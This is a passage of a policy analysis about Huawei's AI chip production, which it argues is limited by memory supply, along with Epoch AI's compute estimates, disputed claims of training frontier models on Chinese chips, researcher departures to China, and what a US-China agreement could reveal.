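Huawei's announcements are a poor guide to how many chips it can make. The company plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Meeting those dates would show that it can design chips on schedule, but its output depends mostly on the supply of memory.

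Chip counts can also mislead, because chips differ in the memory they use. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. About half of the 2026 chips use slower memory, which suits one stage of running a model. About 510,000 more depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Teardowns of the chips Huawei sells in 2027 would therefore be more informative than its sales figures. If output grows using memory from Samsung, that is evidence of smuggling and a reason for more enforcement, whereas growth using memory from China's own CXMT is evidence of independence.

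The memory shortage should ease later in the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. By 2028, the quality of Huawei's chips may therefore be a better indicator of China's computing power than the supply of memory. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking circuits on top of one another, but the first Ascend chip made that way is not due until 2030. Even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei will produce 12–18% as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia will in 2028. Anyone who expects Chinese chips to make the controls useless before 2030 should be able to explain which of these estimates is wrong.

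A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence of independence, but the claims so far are hard to check. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines one by the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but Huawei's own engineers couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them, because software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, but says that they can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. To assess Meituan's model, we therefore need to know how much more time and money its training took than it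 would have on Nvidia's chips. The number of chips alone isn't enough to work that out.

Researchers' departures to China are hard to interpret because the numbers are small. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of 100 lost about 1.7 researchers a year to China. If people leave independently at that rate, four or more will leave in about one year out of 11 by chance alone. A larger sample would help, as would knowing how the new employer's work changes after a researcher arrives. If the employer soon uses a method that the researcher's old team had kept secret, the case for security gets stronger. If the employer improves slowly in many areas, the researcher probably brought skill, which security rules can't keep in the country.

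An agreement with China would be weak evidence of why Chinese labs keep up, since Beijing might sign one either from fear of falling behind or from a sense of security. Its demands would be a clue, because a request for chips suggests dependence on them, whereas an offer of equal limits on both countries suggests confidence. Whether each side can check what the other does matters more for the policy mix, and nothing the two governments have agreed so far lets them do so. The trade board they announced in May appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which the Council on Foreign Relations takes to exclude AI and advanced chips. BigGo Finance reports Trump as saying that the leaders discussed superintelligence in November without going into what it meant. A shared list of tests that a model must pass before a company publishes its weights would be a real change, because both sides could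 check it.
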